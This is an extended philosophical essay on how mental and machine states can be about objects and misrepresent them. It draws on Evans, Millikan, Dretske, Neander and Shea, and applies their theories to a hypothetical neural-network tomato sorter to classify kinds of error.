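Evans rejected what he called the *photograph model* of mental representation, the view that a thought, like a photograph, is of a ball because the ball was the input. He agreed that thoughts based on perception, memory or testimony need a causal link to their object, but he held that the thinker must also know which object the thought is about. This requirement is *Russell's Principle*, after Bertrand Russell. A thinker can meet it by perceiving the object and being able to locate it, by being able to recognise it, or by knowing some fact that is true of it alone.

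*Singular Representation* (Openshaw, 2018) describes two cases on which the views differ. In one, Sam sees two steel spheres that look exactly alike at an exhibition. Later, he has the same beliefs about both. If he then tries to wonder whether "that sphere" is now in Warsaw, he fails to think about either one.

In the harder case, Sam sees one sphere, and then a blow to the head erases all memory of his visit. He returns the next day and sees a different sphere that looks the same. When he later reminisces about "that sphere", his memory derives only from the second sphere, and it is natural to say that he is thinking about that one. The photograph model implies that he is, but Russell's Principle implies that he is not, because nothing he can now do would show that he means one sphere and not the other.

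Evans had two main arguments for this verdict. The first was that a mere difference in causal history could hardly affect what someone thinks if it need not affect their awareness. The second was that knowing which object one is thinking about is a capacity, so it must show in what the thinker can do now, and past causes are not enough. A supporter of the photograph model can reply that both arguments assume that thinking about an object requires knowing which one it is, which is the point in dispute. If a photograph can be of one ball and not another without any such knowledge, we need a reason why a memory can't.

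Evans therefore also tried to explain why the photograph model seems right. Grush reports that Evans partly blamed a confusion of thought with language. A speaker can use a name she picked up from others to refer to someone she could not tell from anyone else, but it doesn't follow that she can think about that person. Evans also appealed to how we interpret each other. When a visitor asks to register a complaint, the receptionist may say "You want to see Mr X", although the visitor has never heard of him. The receptionist knows the visitor's goal and who can help with it. Similarly, we know that Sam means to think about whatever his memory came from, so we supply the sphere as the object of his thought. This explains how the intuition about Sam could be mistaken, but doesn't show that it is.

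The main worry about Russell's Principle is that it demands too much. John Campbell described a tomato behind a mirror that stands at 45 degrees to the line of sight. A second tomato, reflected in the mirror, appears to be exactly where the hidden one is. Someone who doesn't suspect the mirror looks at the reflection and thinks "that tomato". Campbell takes the thought to be about the reflected tomato, even though the thinker is wrong about where it is. Openshaw raises the same objection with the example of a customer who sees a waiter in a mirrored restaurant wall. He argues that on Evans's account the customer has no thought about the waiter at all, which he finds hard to believe.

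Grush answers that the thinker must be able to find the object but need not already know where it is. Evans accepted that someone can think about a beetle eating away inside a beam, if they can locate it, or about an object they see through distorting prisms. A person in front of the mirror could likewise walk around and discover the trick. Grush concedes that Evans never clearly discussed someone unaware of the distortion, and that the text can also be read as saying that this person's thought fails. The generous reading makes Russell's Principle more plausible, and the principle still rules out some cases. For example, someone watching a footballer on television can't locate him by looking, so they can think of him only through a description, such as "the person these pictures come from".

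Other philosophers give the causal source a larger role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) describes François Recanati's theory of "mental files", in which a file refers to the object at the source of its information channel, however poorly the information in the file describes that object.

### What a system without this ability has

The sorter fails Russell's Principle even on the generous reading. Its camera can't move, it keeps no record of a tomato once the picture changes, and it couldn't tell A from B if both came past again. Its output is of a tomato, but on Evans's view the sorter has no thought about that tomato.

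The output still has a content and a source object, and it can still be incorrect. Openshaw suggests that Evans kept names out of the content at this level because, if the content already named an object, merely receiving information would be enough for a thought about it. Evans required more for such a thought, including the ability to think of the object as having other properties. The sorter can only produce "ripe" or "unripe" for whatever is in front of it. So when we write that an output is of tomato B, we are reporting a fact about the camera and the belt, not crediting the network with a thought about that tomato.

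Being able to act on objects would not by itself fill the gap. Suppose the engineers add a gate that removes a tomato two seconds after the output "unripe". If the belt slips, the gate removes a neighbouring tomato instead of the one the output is of. Evans similarly held that a thought based on information is *well grounded* only if the object the thinker identifies is also the source of the information.

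People can also be wrong about which object their information is about. In *On Clear and Confused Ideas*, Ruth Garrett Millikan recounts how her mother, at three, saw her own father come home without his beard and insisted that he was her Uncle Albert. She cried when he wouldn't admit it. Her thought that the man was mean could be about her father or her uncle, because her eyes gave her information about her father but she identified him as her uncle. Millikan calls this a confused idea.

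The ability to recognise when new information comes from the same object as before helps a thinker avoid such confusion. Evans called this *re-identification* and thought it central to how people gather information about individuals. A sorter that followed each tomato along the belt, and combined its weight from a set of scales with its colour from the camera, would have a simple version of this ability. Its record could then be wrong in a new way, by combining the colour of tomato A with the weight of tomato B.

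### A different sense of "information"

Evans called states like percepts and photographs "informational states", using "information" in a different sense from Dretske's. Millikan (2009), in *Contrast with Evans on Information-Based Thoughts*, an appendix to the same book, points out that Evans first referred his readers to J. J. Gibson, a psychologist of perception. Gibson located information in the energy that reaches the sense organs, such as light, whereas Evans located it in the photograph or the percept and allowed garbled information and informational states that are of nothing. Millikan calls Evans's conception "glaringly inconsistent" with Gibson's.

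She thinks Gibson uses "information" in a sense close to Dretske's, on which information can't be false and existed before there were any animals to use it. For Gibson, information about a tomato would be in the light it reflects. Evans, by contrast, could allow the output "ripe" to have the content that the tomato is ripe even when it is not.

The output can have this content even if the tomato in front of the camera lacks the property. On Millikan's reading, the content consists of the properties the source object would need to have for a properly working mechanism to produce the same output. In the photograph, for example, bad film made a red ball look orange. A properly working camera would have produced that picture from an orange ball, so "orange" is part of the content.

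This allows for error only by relying on a notion of working properly that Evans never explained. Millikan argues that "accuracy", "malfunction" and perhaps even "reliable" need to be analysed first. She has a point about reliability. The sorter's score depends on which tomatoes it gets, so we can't call it reliable just by counting its successes. We also have to decide which tomatoes it ought to handle and what it ought to detect.

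Despite Millikan's criticism, we can still use the open sentence to state what an output ascribes and the source object to state what it is of. But the criticism shows that they can't provide the standard for judging the mechanism. For each of the 40 red unripe tomatoes, we can write down the content Ripe(*x*), find the tomato that was under the camera and see that it isn't ripe. We still can't tell whether the sorter malfunctioned, or whether it worked as it should and we wrote down the wrong content.

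## Where the standard of correct working comes from

Whether the sorter malfunctioned on the 40 red unripe tomatoes depends on what it was supposed to do. Philosophers call this its *function*, and a failure to do it a *malfunction*. A thing can have a function that it isn't performing, or even can't perform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of the pineal gland, whose function is to secrete the hormone melatonin. A damaged gland that can't secrete any still has that function.

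Saying that a part is supposed to do something doesn't imply that anyone should want it to. A tapeworm's hooks are defective if they fail to grip, even though the failure benefits the host. Most philosophers who explain content by function think functions depend on descriptive facts, but they disagree about which ones.

### Why being usual is not enough

The simplest proposal, which some philosophers accept, is that a thing malfunctions when it doesn't do what things of its kind usually do. These philosophers often start from Robert Cummins's idea that a part's function is its contribution to some complex activity of the whole system. That idea alone gives no function to a part that can no longer contribute, so they try to include such parts by appealing to what parts of that kind usually do.

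Millikan's standard counterexample to the view that the usual outcome sets the standard of correct working is sperm. A sperm has the function of fertilising an egg, yet nearly all sperm die without doing so. If the usual outcome set the standard, dying would be correct working and fertilisation an anomaly. A defender could reply that the function is only to swim, which far more sperm manage, but this reply still relies on the rare successes. Sperm also use up sugar, and nobody thinks that is what they are for. Swimming is different because the few sperm that reached eggs got there by swimming, and their descendants inherited the equipment.

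The tomato sorter could be in the same position. In a season when most of the crop turns red early, it might wrongly label 700 of 1,000 tomatoes "ripe". A standard based on that season would count these outputs as normal. One could use an earlier season instead, but something other than frequency would have to explain why that season sets the standard.

### Selection over generations

*Etiological* theories find the standard in a thing's history. Karen Neander (1991) defined the function of an organism's part as what such parts did in its ancestors that contributed to their fitness and so caused natural selection to favour the genes behind the part. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) uses cats' whiskers as an example. Whiskers are for finding the way around because they helped ancestral cats do so, and this is true even of a cat that keeps bumping into things. Distant history can give the wrong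 function, since penguins' ancestors used their forelimbs to fly but penguins' flippers are not for flying. Some theorists therefore count only recent selection.

*Teleosemantic* theories use such functions to explain content. In Millikan's version, a representation passes from a producer, which makes it, to a consumer, which responds to it, and the two have evolved or learned to cooperate. A beaver that slaps the water with its tail is a producer, and the beavers that hear the slap and dive are consumers. To find the content of the slap:

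1. Identify what the consumers did that helped their ancestors survive. They dived and escaped danger.
2. Look at the past occasions on which this worked.
3. Ask how the signal had to correspond to the world for the response to succeed. There had to be danger at the place and time of the slap.

The content of a beaver's tail slap is therefore that there is danger here now, and a slap when there is no danger is false. Even if most slaps are false alarms, the content stays the same, provided that enough were true for diving to benefit beavers. Millikan writes "Normal" with a capital N for the conditions that explain past successes, even if those conditions were rare. Her account also avoids Dretske's requirement that a signal make its content certain.

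Neander's account emphasises the producer of a state. As Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) summarise her view in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, a perceptual state represents a particular feature because its function is to be reliably produced by that feature. She therefore takes a toad's prey-detecting state to represent something small, dark and moving, whereas on Millikan's account it represents food. The difference is one of emphasis, since Millikan, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, rejects the reading on which the producer plays no part in fixing content.

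In the sorter, the producer is the part of the network that turns pixels into *h*'s activation, and the consumer is whatever acts on *h*, such as the output unit. When a red unripe tomato passes, the producer may have responded as it was shaped to, even though the consumer did not get the ripe tomato it needed. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a misrepresentation. But the sorter has no ancestors, so neither account applies unless something other than natural selection can provide functions.

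### Learning and stabilised outcomes

Dretske's 1988 book *Explaining Behavior* explains how an internal state can acquire a standard of correct working through an individual animal's learning. Suppose a rat has an internal state that occurs only when a certain tone sounds, and pressing a lever brings food only during the tone. At first the state has no effect on whether the rat presses the lever. The food then reinforces pressing during the tone, and the state comes to cause pressing because the state indicates the tone. From then on, the state has the function of indicating the tone. If a squeaking door later triggers the state when no tone is sounding, the state misrepresents the tone as present.

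Dretske's 1988 account improves on the learning period in his earlier theory. Fodor had asked what would have happened if a fox had turned up before the pupil finished learning "dog". On the 1988 account, the state's content depends on what the state actually indicated when learning made the connection, not on what else could have set it off. The sorter's training set contained no red unripe tomatoes, so firing for one had no influence on the weights of *h*. But redness and ripeness always went together in that set, so it doesn't settle whether training recruited *h* for indicating redness or ripeness.

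The rat also had its indicator before learning began, whereas training a network builds the indicator and connects it to the output at the same time.

Nicholas Shea's 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science* uses one concept, the *task function*, to cover both selection and learning. A task function is an outcome that is both robust and stabilised. It is robust if the system brings it about from a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances. It is stabilised if past success in producing it helps explain why the system still produces it. Natural selection and learning from feedback can both stabilise an outcome, and an outcome can also stabilise itself by keeping the individual organism alive. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes what these have in common as a process that determines which dispositions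 survive, in one organism or in its descendants.

In Shea's theory, a component represents something when it carries information that helps explain how the system performs its task function. The sorter's task function is plausibly to label ripe tomatoes "ripe". The sorter does this for tomatoes of many shapes and sizes because of feedback from the labels. Harding remarks that task functions are easier to state for trained networks than for animals, because engineers write down the objective.

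### What gradient descent selects

The usual training procedure, *gradient descent*, changes each weight by the rule

*w*<sub>new</sub> = *w* − *η* ∂*L*/∂*w*,

where *L* is the loss and *η* sets the size of the step. For a weight that leads from unit *i* into hidden unit *j*,

∂*L*/∂*w<sub>ji</sub>* = (∂*L*/∂*a<sub>j</sub>*) · *f*′(*z<sub>j</sub>*) · *a<sub>i</sub>*,

where *z<sub>j</sub>* is the sum that unit *j* passes through its function *f*. The first factor says how the loss would change if the unit's activation rose slightly. So the weights into *h* changed as they did because of the effect that *h* had on the output. Etiological theories look for this kind of fact, since the unit is the way it is because of what it did earlier.

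Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that training is a form of artificial selection, and that the function of a configuration of weights depends on its role in lowering the loss. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) also compares training with selection. Random initial weights provide the variation, and gradient descent strengthens the patterns that reduce error and weakens the rest. Unlike natural selection, which acts on competing individuals and random mutations, gradient descent adjusts a single network by calculated amounts.

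The philosopher Elliott Sober held that selection requires a population. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, argues that it doesn't, using an example from Richard Dawkins and Neander. A combination lock has 23 wheels of 26 letters each, and one target phrase. Someone who spun every wheel once a second would need about 10<sup>25</sup> years to hit the phrase. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, the expected time is about ten minutes, even if the letters must be found in order. There is only one lock, and nothing reproduces. Arthur calls this *cumulative selection*, which has three conditions: features vary at random, some states last longer than others, and each state's persistence is similar to that of recent ones. He counts neural networks among the examples.

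The condition of random variation is an awkward fit, because apart from the starting weights and the order of the examples, little in gradient descent is random. But it is hard to see why this should matter for function. Suppose the engineers made two copies of the network for each weight, one with the weight slightly higher and one with it slightly lower, and kept the copy with the lower loss. That would be a contest between actual rivals. For a small change *ε*,

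*L*(*w* ± *ε*) ≈ *L*(*w*) ± *ε* ∂*L*/∂*w*,

so the derivative predicts the winner without anyone building the copies. It would be strange if *h* gained a function from the contest but not from a calculation with the same result. Justin Garson has argued on other grounds that selection needs no copying. On his view it is enough that some items persist and others do not because of their effects, which would cover connections in a brain and presumably weights in a network.

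The formula also applies to *g*, the unit that matches *h* but has no outgoing connections. If *g* never had any, its activation never affected the loss, so the first factor was always zero and training never changed its weights. Its match with *h* is a coincidence, and *g* has no function. If the engineers instead cut its connections after training, *g* has the same kind of history as *h*. It still has a function but can't perform it, like the damaged gland. Both histories could produce exactly the same network, so we couldn't tell which one happened by measuring the finished network.

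### When training has several stages

The stages of a language model's training can set different standards. In pre-training, gradient descent improves the model's predictions of the next token in a text. In one common method of fine-tuning, people rate the model's answers, a second network learns to predict the ratings, and that network's scores guide further changes to the model. Repeating a popular myth may be an excellent prediction of how a web page continues, but raters may mark it down as an answer. Whether the model is mistaken in repeating the myth depends on which stage sets the standard.

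Theories that count only recent selection suggest that the standard comes from the last stage of training, but the comparison with evolution is imperfect here. Random mutations tend to degrade a part of an organism unless selection keeps removing the damaged versions, so a complex part that survives is probably still useful. Plain gradient descent, by contrast, does not change a weight that has no effect on the loss. A unit can therefore come through fine-tuning unchanged either because it helps meet the new objective or because it has no effect on it. Fine-tuning has helped to maintain the unit only in the first case; in the second, the unit is more like a vestigial part, such as an emu's wings.

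It may therefore be a mistake to choose one training stage for the whole model. Harding describes BERT, a language model that learned to fill in missing words and to judge whether one sentence follows another. Engineers might then tune it to recognise grammatical sentences. Both stages could have shaped a pattern of activations that tracks parts of speech, while another pattern might get its function from only one.

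*In-context learning* is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. Harding leaves open whether it can stabilise anything. Success at such a task doesn't affect how the model treats the next user's text, so the task seems to lack the right history. However, Millikan allows a new item to derive its function from the mechanism that produced it. If training gave the model a general mechanism for picking up tasks, its activations during a new task could derive their functions from that mechanism.

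Models also compete with each other. Developers may train several and release the best, and Harding points out that less successful models soon fall out of use. But this selects whole models, including any useless units they contain. It also resembles an example Neander used for contrast, in which gravel is poured through finer and finer meshes. The smallest stones reach the bottom, but the meshes didn't make them small. Likewise, picking the best of twenty finished sorters wouldn't explain how any of them came to detect redness.

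### Design and use

People are involved in all these histories. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) argues that machine learning always requires an objective that a person has chosen, even when nobody labels the data. Perhaps the standard comes directly from what people intend. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) lists theories that base an artifact's function on its designers' intentions, its users' practices, its role in a larger system, or its history of selection and use.

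Intentions have content themselves, so they can't be the ultimate source of content. The same is true of the teacher's thoughts in Fodor's example. Intentions can still give tools their functions, and most people would say that a spoon gets its function this way.

Networks raise a further difficulty because nobody designs their parts. In *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024), Hurshman argues that the components of opaque networks have no functions derived from intentions. The 2026 conference abstract *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* reports the argument as being that engineers could give a component such a function only if they had beliefs about how it works, which they lack. The sorter's engineers wanted to find ripe tomatoes, but they had no intentions about *h* and may not know it exists.

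The abstract bases its reply on *deployment functions*. A system has the deployment function of doing *X* if people design, deploy or use it to do *X*. A component has the function of doing *F* if it contributes to the system's deployment function by doing *F*, even if nobody knows about the component. For example, ancient Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans did not know this, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and the minerals helped. The abstract therefore holds that the minerals had the function of forming those structures. Similarly, *h* has a function if it helps the sorter do what the firm uses the sorter for, whatever happened in training.

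The proposal allows for malfunction because the system as a whole is supposed to do something. But a component that has never contributed anything has no function under the definition. If *h* is stuck on, we can call it faulty only by comparing it with how it worked earlier or how it works in other copies of the sorter. Neither comparison is possible for a unit that was useless from the start in a one-off network. Users can also want different things, so a false sentence from a chatbot may be a fault for someone who uses it for facts but not for someone who uses it for fiction. A defender can accept that whether something is faulty depends on its use, just as a knife too blunt for surgery can be fine for butter.

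The main argument for deployment functions is that they suit the work of interpretability researchers, who study the insides of networks. These researchers mostly want to predict failures and make models work better for us, concerns that the abstract describes as "largely ahistorical". That description is only partly right, because training history also matters to their work. Heap and colleagues compared trained networks with untrained ones to find out what learning had added. An engineer who wants to know why the sorter mislabels red unripe tomatoes will also want to know that the training set contained none. The training set can explain the mislabelling, but to judge whether it is a failure, the engineer will normally look to what the firm needs now.

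### Swampman and the accidental network

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a human being. This duplicate, Swampman, would walk, talk and answer questions just as the original would. Yet he has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so on the historical accounts his heart has no function and his brain states have no content. Many people find this hard to believe. If he stepped round a puddle, we would explain this by saying he saw it, as we would for anyone else.

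Etiological theorists can accept this result, because they usually aim to describe what representation is, as chemists do with water. People can be good at recognising water without being experts on its nature. There is also wide agreement, on separate grounds, that exact duplicates can differ in what their thoughts refer to. Swampman, for example, can't remember the original's wedding, even if he pictures it vividly, because he wasn't there.

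Shea's reply, as Landau and Keren describe it, is more moderate. Swampman has no settled content when he first appears, but he acquires it as he interacts with his surroundings, gets feedback and develops stable patterns of success. A critic may answer that the explanation of how he avoided the first puddle seems just as good as the one for the hundredth.

But critics also need a standard of correct working. Suppose lightning creates a copy of a man with a leaky heart valve. We would like to call the duplicate's valve defective, but he has no history that determines what the valve is for. We could compare him with other people, but he isn't related to any of them, and the sperm example showed that what is usual isn't enough to set the standard. Or we could say that the valve is bad for him because it threatens his survival. That accounts for the valve without appealing to history, but it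 is unclear how we could use the same standard to decide when one of his perceptual states is false.

In the machine version, a random number generator happens to produce the exact weights of the trained sorter. This differs from copying the file, because a copy's weights come from the training that produced the original. With 1,000 weights of 16 bits each, and every setting equally likely, the odds would be 1 in 2<sup>16,000</sup>. Nobody will ever see this happen, but the case is useful because the accounts have different implications for it.

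On the strictly historical accounts, the accidental sorter's *h* has no function, and calling a green tomato "ripe" is not an error. Shea's reply to Swampman helps less here, because Swampman can learn but the sorter's weights are fixed, so feedback can't stabilise its outputs from within. Only the firm's decision to keep the sorter could stabilise them. On the deployment account, the sorter has a function as soon as the firm installs it to find ripe tomatoes. This seems right, because an engineer who had to repair the trained sorter and the accidental one would look for the same faults.

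That verdict suggests that a machine people use can be faulty even if it lacks the relevant history. It doesn't carry over to Swampman, because nobody uses him. It also doesn't refute historical accounts of correct working in animals, because use can supply a standard of its own, as when someone starts using a piece of driftwood as a bench.

### One sorter, two standards

The firm later uses the same sorter, with the same weights, to pick tomatoes for a display in which every tomato must be red. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026) distinguishes two functions of a machine-learning system. The *effect function* is what the system's behaviour is meant to achieve directly, here sorting pictures into two classes. The *purpose function* is the state of affairs that this is supposed to contribute to. A system can perform its effect function well and still fail badly at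 its purpose function, as when someone classifies pictures of faces in order to detect criminals. The sorter's effect function is unchanged, but its purpose function is now a red display.

Assume that training set ripeness as the standard, because people assigned the labels for ripeness. The 1,000 tomatoes from the earlier test then come out as follows:

| Tomatoes | Number | Output | By the training labels | For the display |
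|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ripe and red | 450 | "ripe" | correct | correct |
| Ripe and green-skinned | 50 | "unripe" | wrong | correct |
| Unripe and red | 40 | "ripe" | wrong | correct |
| Unripe and green-skinned | 10 | "ripe" | wrong | wrong |
| Unripe and green-skinned | 450 | "unripe" | correct | correct |

The sorter makes 100 errors by the training standard and 10 by the display standard, although nothing inside it has changed. On the deployment account, the new standard applies as soon as the new use begins. On a historical account, the old standard still applies, and the firm has found a use for a sorter that sorts by redness when it should sort by ripeness. If the firm keeps the sorter for years because it fills the display well, and scraps others that do it badly, a theory that counts recent selection could eventually give the same result as the deployment account.

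The display standard is the useful one for the firm, since nobody would pay to repair the other 90 outputs. We still need the training set to explain how *h* got its weights. Only the 10 green unripe tomatoes labelled "ripe" are errors under both standards, so anyone who reports the sorter's error rate has to say which standard they are using.

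## Classifying garbled outputs and outputs with no input

The sorter is wrong by either standard about the 10 green, unripe tomatoes it labels "ripe", but an engineer who knows this still doesn't know what to repair. Grease on the lens, a jammed unit or an odd lamp could each have caused the same output. Which fault occurred also affects whether the output still represents a tomato, and therefore whether it misrepresents one.

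### False of something, or of nothing

In remarks that Millikan quotes, Evans classifies two kinds of fault. He holds that two informational states embody the same information if they result from the same event, even if one of them has it "garbled in various ways". Suppose the camera takes one picture of an unripe tomato and sends it to two copies of the sorter, one through a good cable and the other through a bad one. The copy with the good cable outputs "unripe" and the other outputs "ripe". The two outputs have incompatible contents, but for Evans they embody the same information because both result from the same encounter with the same tomato.

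Evans also says that a state can be "of nothing" when no object served as input at the time, for example when electrical noise in a dark camera produces a reddish patch.

The open sentence explains why only the garbled output is false of something. With the bad cable, the source object *s* takes the place of *x*, and Ripe(*s*) is false. With the dark camera, there is no *s*, so the sentence stays open. The output still ascribes ripeness, and a gate wired to it would still open, but the ascription isn't true or false of anything. Similarly, someone who writes a diagnosis on a medical form that belongs to no patient hasn't misdiagnosed anyone.

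An output with no source object is different from one whose source object is the wrong kind. If a red rubber ball rolls under the camera and the sorter outputs "ripe", the output is about the ball and is false.

### Six faults in the sorter

Four questions help to classify a faulty output:

1. Was there a source object?
2. Did the output depend on it? That is, could a different tomato have changed the output, with everything else the same?
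3. Did the mechanism malfunction?
4. Do the predicates fit the object?

In the six cases below, the sorter always outputs "ripe". We can take the engineers' label as the content and ripeness as the standard.

In the first case, red grease on the lens makes everything in the camera's image redder. A pale green, unripe tomato then appears red enough to set off *h*, though a dark green one would not. The output is clearly garbled, because it is of the pale tomato and depended on it, but the tomato isn't ripe.

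In the second case, the camera fails to clear its sensor and records two tomatoes in one picture. Suppose *h* responds to average redness on a scale from 0 to 1 and fires above 0.5. Tomato A is ripe and has a redness of 0.9, while B is unripe and has a redness of 0.2. If A contributes a share *λ* of the exposure, the average is

0.9*λ* + 0.2(1 − *λ*) = 0.2 + 0.7*λ*,

so *h* fires when *λ* is above about 0.43. Both tomatoes were input, so on Evans's definition the output is of both. A photograph's content could have a variable for each, but "ripe" has only one place to fill, and it is true of A and false of B.

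Evans faced a similar problem with a person's stored information about an object, which can come from several encounters. According to Openshaw, Evans appealed to the *dominant source* of the information. If A's share is 0.45, this rule oddly makes the sorter's output false, because B is the dominant source by exposure. Yet the redness seems to have come from A, of which the output is true, since a second tomato like B in A's place would have turned *h* off, while a second tomato like A in B's place would have left it on. We could measure dominance by influence on the output instead, but B has some influence too, since a darker tomato in its place (0.1) would also have turned *h* off, so the account doesn't identify a single source when two mix this closely.

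Evans drew a harsher conclusion about thoughts. In Openshaw's example, Alice is not paying attention and gathers information from many small ginger cats. If she then tries to think about "that cat", she may fail to think anything at all.

In the third case, the lens cap is on, and noise in the sensor happens to look enough like a red tomato to set off *h*. No light from any object reached the sensor, so the output is of nothing, even if a ripe tomato is under the capped camera. It is less clear whether the mechanism malfunctioned. Every sensor has some noise, and the training set contained only pictures of tomatoes, so the labels don't determine the right output for a dark picture.

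The fourth case is harder. The unit *h* is stuck on when an unripe tomato passes in front of the camera. The tomato's picture enters the network, so under Evans's definition the tomato is the input, and "ripe" is false of it. But the output would have been the same for any tomato, so it doesn't result from this one, and it is hard to see how it could embody a garbled version of information from it. Evans's definition of "of" depends on what the input was, and his remark about garbling depends on what the state resulted from. These are usually the same, but they differ when the unit is stuck.

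In the fifth case, a ripe tomato passes the same jammed unit, and the output is right by luck. By the earlier condition, the mechanism worked accurately on an occasion if and only if φ(*s*). The tomato is ripe, so this condition is met even though *h* played no part in producing the output. We should also require that the output depended on *s*. The mechanism then counts as failing for the ripe tomato as well as the unripe one.

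We could go further and deny that either output is of the tomato, which would put the jammed unit in the same class as the capped lens. But then we could no longer make the natural complaint that the sorter labelled *this* unripe tomato "ripe".

In the last case, all the equipment works, but a red warning lamp elsewhere in the building shines on the belt. A pale green, unripe tomato reflects enough of the red light to activate *h*, though a dark green one would not.

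| Case | Source object | Output depended on it | Malfunction | "Ripe" fits | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greasy lens, unripe tomato | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Garbled, false of the tomato |
| Double exposure | Two | On both | Yes | A only | True of A, false of B |
| Lens cap on | None | – | Unclear | – | Of nothing |
| *h* stuck on, unripe tomato | In view | No | Yes | No | False of the tomato, or of nothing |
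| *h* stuck on, ripe tomato | In view | No | Yes | Yes | True by luck, or of nothing |
| Red light, unripe tomato | Yes | Yes | No | No | Garbled, false of the tomato |

### Faulty equipment and unhelpful surroundings

The greasy lens and the red light could produce exactly the same pixel values, and so the same activations. Whether there was a malfunction then depends on what counts as part of the sorter. If the engineers built a white lamp into the machine and it turned red, the sorter malfunctioned. If they rely on the building's lighting, the same red light is part of the environment. An engineer needs this distinction to decide what to fix. Does it also affect whether the output is an error?

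*Sensory malfunctions, limitations, and trade-offs* describes teleological accounts on which a sensory error involves a departure from the species' normal functioning, and so a malfunction. If we apply the same idea to the sorter, it made no error under the red light, because its state performed its function.

Neander's more recent theory (2013 and 2017) ties a perceptual state's content to the feature that is supposed to produce it, and gives a different result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a visual state that is supposed to occur in response to red. If something that isn't red triggers it in unusual viewing conditions, the state seems to misrepresent, even though the eye and brain are healthy. A frog that snaps at a small, dark, moving object that isn't food makes no visual error, because its visual system was never sensitive to nutrition. By the same reasoning,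 if *h* has the function of responding to red tomatoes, it represents the 40 red unripe ones correctly and misrepresents a green one under the red lamp.

Whether a state misrepresents depends on how we describe its function, as Dretske found with certain ocean bacteria. These contain tiny magnets that draw them towards magnetic north and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their death. The internal magnets then misrepresent if their function is to indicate low oxygen, but are correct if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Dretske concluded that this was not an unambiguous case of error. Likewise, under the red lamp *h* is wrong if it is supposed to indicate ripe tomatoes or red ones, and right if it is supposed to indicate reddish light at the lens. Inspecting the equipment and the lamp therefore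 can't settle the red-light case unless we also know which content *h* has.

People also make errors when their eyes are healthy and conditions are normal. Rubner (2023), in *Theories of perceptual content and cases of reliable spatial misperception*, draws on an experiment by Nundy and colleagues (2000). Participants turned a line until it seemed to continue one arm of an angle. Their settings showed that they saw 30° angles as about 33° and 150° angles as about 147°. Rubner infers that 30° angles normally cause the visual state that represents 33°, while 33° angles cause one that represents 36°. A philosopher who ties error to malfunction could answer that the first state represents 30°, but would then have to explain why people set the line as if the angle were larger.

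*Sensory malfunctions, limitations, and trade-offs* likewise argues that normal functioning can be inaccurate, because sensory systems involve trade-offs. It proposes judging these systems using an *ideal observer*, a hypothetical system from vision science that makes the best possible use of the evidence. This helps with the 40 red unripe tomatoes, which the sorter gets wrong with a clean lens in white light. If their pictures differ in texture from those of ripe tomatoes, an ideal observer could use the difference, and the sorter has a limitation that more training might remove. If the pictures don't differ at all, no system could do better with this camera.

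### Must information be true?

Evans spoke of garbled information, but for Dretske information can't be false, and neither can *indication*, his later notion. Whether a signal carries information also depends on its surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats Dretske's example of a neighbourhood where a ringing doorbell has always meant a visitor. If people start making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels start ringing them, the sound no longer indicates a visitor, even when one is there. Similarly, if stray red light is a real possibility for the sorter, its outputs for ripe tomatoes no longer carry the information that the tomatoes are ripe, though they remain correct.

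Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, also requires truth. He defines semantic information as data that are well-formed, meaningful and truthful. The last condition is the *veridicality thesis*. Floridi was responding to a theory that Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap published in 1952, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. They measured the information in a sentence *s* by

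inf(*s*) = log<sub>2</sub>(1 / *p*(*s*)),

where *p*(*s*) is the probability of *s* before any evidence, with every possible case equally likely. With one tomato that is either ripe or not, "ripe" has a probability of 1/2 and carries 1 bit, whether or not it is true. By this measure, each output of the jammed unit carries 1 bit, although its mutual information with ripeness is 0. The measure captures how much a sentence rules out, not how much anyone can learn from the fact that the sorter produced it.

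A contradiction has a probability of 0, so on this measure it carries infinite information. Bar-Hillel and Carnap accepted this, and remarked that such a sentence is too informative to be true. Floridi thought the theory had gone wrong. Requiring information to be true removes the problem, but it also excludes every ordinary falsehood, which solving the problem doesn't require. Other philosophers measure information by closeness to the whole truth, which avoids the paradox and still allows false statements to carry information.

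The encyclopedia's catering example shows why someone might want that. If exactly 200 guests are coming, "201 guests" is false and "between 100 and 200 guests" is true, but the caterer would rather have the false figure. Floridi accepts that the false figure may be more informative and denies only that it is information. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how to use the word "information", and some philosophers conclude that there is more than one legitimate concept of information.

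The different uses of "information" are compatible in the sorter's case. With grease on the lens, the output "ripe" carries no information, in Dretske's sense, that the tomato is ripe. It may still carry true information, since an engineer who knows about the grease can tell from it that the tomato isn't dark green. In Evans's sense, the output embodies the same information as a clean picture from the same event, but in garbled form. If the output's content comes from a function or a label, that content is false. The dispute over the word affects the verdict on whether the sorter misrepresented the tomato only for someone who holds that a state's content is simply the information it carries. On that view, the sorter hasn't misrepresented the tomato as ripe, because none of its states had that content.

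### "There is a ripe tomato here"

The lens-cap output avoids being false only because we wrote its content as an open sentence. Suppose that "ripe" instead has an existential content, namely that there is a ripe tomato under the camera now:

∃*x* (Tomato(*x*) & Here(*x*) & Ripe(*x*)).

This content is false when the belt is empty. Because it specifies the place and time, it also avoids the earlier objection that an existential content would be true whenever the batch contained a ripe tomato.

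Millikan's theory gives a reason to prefer this reading. On her account, a beaver's tail slap is false when there is no danger. Similarly, a gate that acts on "ripe" works only if a ripe tomato is there, so it fails whether the tomato is unripe or missing.

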